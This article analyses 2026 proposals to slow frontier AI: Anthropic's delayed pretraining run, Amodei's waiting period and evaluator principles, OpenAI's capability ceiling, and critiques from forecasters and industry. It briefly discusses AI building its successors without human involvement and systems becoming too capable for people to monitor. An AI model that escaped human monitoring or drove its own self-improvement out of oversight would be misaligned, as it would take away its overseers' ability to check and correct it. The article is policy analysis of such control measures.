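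Permanent safety work may slow development more than the pauses did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI already uses an extra 20% of compute for safety monitoring. If all of OpenAI's work required 20% more compute, the company would take about 12 weeks to make up the difference, with its compute growing 2.2-fold a year. This one-time delay would be more than three times as long as its two training pauses combined.

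### Can outsiders check Anthropic's delay?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule, and only Anthropic will decide when its safeguards are good enough to start. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. METR's assessment makes this somewhat more plausible, because it included unreleased models that had finished training only shortly before.

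Tech Trenches is scornful of the announcement but believes that something was delayed. Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus of 26 October that it had "recently" chosen to put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus could have legal consequences. Anthropic therefore made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei's essay, which gave the public more detail about the delay. Most headlines presented the delay as new.

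More importantly, the delay may not slow progress much. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas on smaller models during those six weeks, and the chips reserved for pretraining can do other work. If better methods improve efficiency 3.7-fold a year, the old trend in Whitfill and colleagues' model, the gain over six weeks is about 16%. A January run could then match a November run that used 16% more chips.

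The AI Futures Project, which forecasts how fast AI may develop, has tried to estimate the net effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the project's model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two or three days later. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The number depends on many assumptions about how research works, but a small effect seems right, since Anthropic delayed one training run rather than all its research.

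Outsiders can't know what Anthropic or OpenAI would have released without the pauses, or how far their rivals used the time to catch up. A first sign of what Anthropic's delay changed should come in January, when the company has to start the run or explain why it is waiting longer.

### Plans for a lasting slower pace

Before the present dispute, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier AI improves each year. It didn't specify a rate or a way to measure it, and both would be hard to agree on. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied so much with the scoring method that an inspector could find the company either near its old pace or far above it.

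In 2026, employees of frontier developers supported the cause in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In his first essay, in September, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly control the pace of AI, and the United States would cooperate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

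Amodei turned these ideas into five principles for a law in his second essay, on 30 November:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.
3. Embedded evaluators would check whether safety measures are adequate and work as described.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement.
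5. The government could block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The third principle would help with the doubts about Anthropic's own delay. An evaluator with access to training schedules could confirm the original date, watch what the company did with its chips and report when pretraining began.

Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic had privately promoted a weaker bill. According to Tech Trenches, a draft that leaked in October would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only when the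 model posed an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An Anthropic policy lead then said the company would revise the language on state laws.

### How much would a waiting period slow development?

Amodei's speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. This would give people time to study each model before it helped to build the next one. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exception for safety, security and alignment research.

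Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each model, with help throughout from its newest finished model. If all research stopped during a 60-day wait, the cycle would lengthen to 240 days, and the company would finish about 1.5 models a year instead of two. With a 90-day wait under the same condition, the cycle would be 270 days and the company would finish about 1.35 models a year.

But researchers could carry on with the previous model's help. If v is their speed with the old model divided by their speed with the new one, then:

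extra time = length of the wait × (1 − v)

At half speed, for example, researchers do 30 days' worth of work during a 60-day wait, so they finish 30 days late. The table adds each delay to the 180-day cycle:

| Length of the wait | All research stops | Old model gives half the speed | Old model gives 80% of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 days (8%) | 7 days (4%) | 3 days (2%) |
| 60 days | 60 days (33%) | 30 days (17%) | 12 days (7%) |
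| 90 days | 90 days (50%) | 45 days (25%) | 18 days (10%) |

The proposal's main attraction is that the wait slows research only slightly when a new model is a little more useful to researchers than the old one, but much more when each new model greatly speeds up their work. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running out of control.

If a developer launched models every five weeks, as Anthropic did in 2026, the waits for successive models would overlap. Its researchers would always work with a model one to three versions behind the newest.

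Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if Anthropic maintained it throughout. He stresses that these figures are very uncertain. For the longer wait, he also generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement. A rule that applied only to significantly more capable models could tempt companies to improve their models in many small steps.

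Anthropic's own 14 days are hard to verify. Tech Trenches notes that the company decides which work counts as safety research, and that Amodei doesn't mention anyone checking or publishing a log of how staff use the new model.

### OpenAI's moving ceiling

OpenAI proposes limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. In its 30 November statement, it argues that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people can't understand it. The limit would rise as confidence in safety methods grew and as people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI thinks the test at the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the model.

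OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations to set the thresholds. A model with a perplexity of 8 predicts text as well as one that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, and a lower perplexity is better. Developers can measure perplexity before they add reinforcement learning, and training on popular benchmarks wouldn't lower it much. But their figures would be comparable only if they used the same text and counted tokens in the same way.

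OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has improved over time and, according to Mowshowitz, has asked other developers to do the same. But a company at the ceiling could keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to build a far more capable system from it. The other evaluations would have to detect that gain, and many of them are already saturated.

Altman expects monitoring and alignment to be the immediate limits on progress, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He calls the ceiling a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI hasn't proposed a number, a date or anyone to enforce it. The ceiling is therefore much less specific than Amodei's waiting period, which a legislator could already specify in days.

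### Too slow for some, too fast for others

Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks it falls far short. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Lifland and his colleagues think making them that small would take many years of slower development, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so a long slowdown probably requires an international agreement.

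They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. They would also rather limit the compute that companies can use for AI research than adopt Amodei's fifth principle, which would require officials to judge whether each model is safe enough. Lifland thinks such judgements will remain contested while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

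Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. A 90-day wait is clearly too short if Lifland is right about how long alignment will take, but a multi-year pause would give up large benefits for little extra safety if Amodei is right. Knowing how well current alignment methods work on much more capable models would help settle this, but so far researchers have tested these methods mostly on problems they already understand.

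Critics in the industry object for the opposite reason. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei wants to control AI but has no plan to control the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks established companies would write the rules and keep newcomers out. Tech Trenches similarly argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford evaluators and waiting periods more easily than a small rival can. The proposed law would cover only developers at or near the frontier, which would exempt most small companies but not those trying to catch up with the leaders.

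In late September, President Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the United States would not slow down, the Associated Press reported. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that several top developers, including Anthropic, have signed an agreement with him to police themselves. His administration has still delayed individual models on security grounds, and in June he asked companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before general release. Such checks can delay a launch by a month, but developers can keep training the next model in the meantime.

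*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports growing calls for new restrictions on AI as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. The new Congress meets in January, the month Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model.
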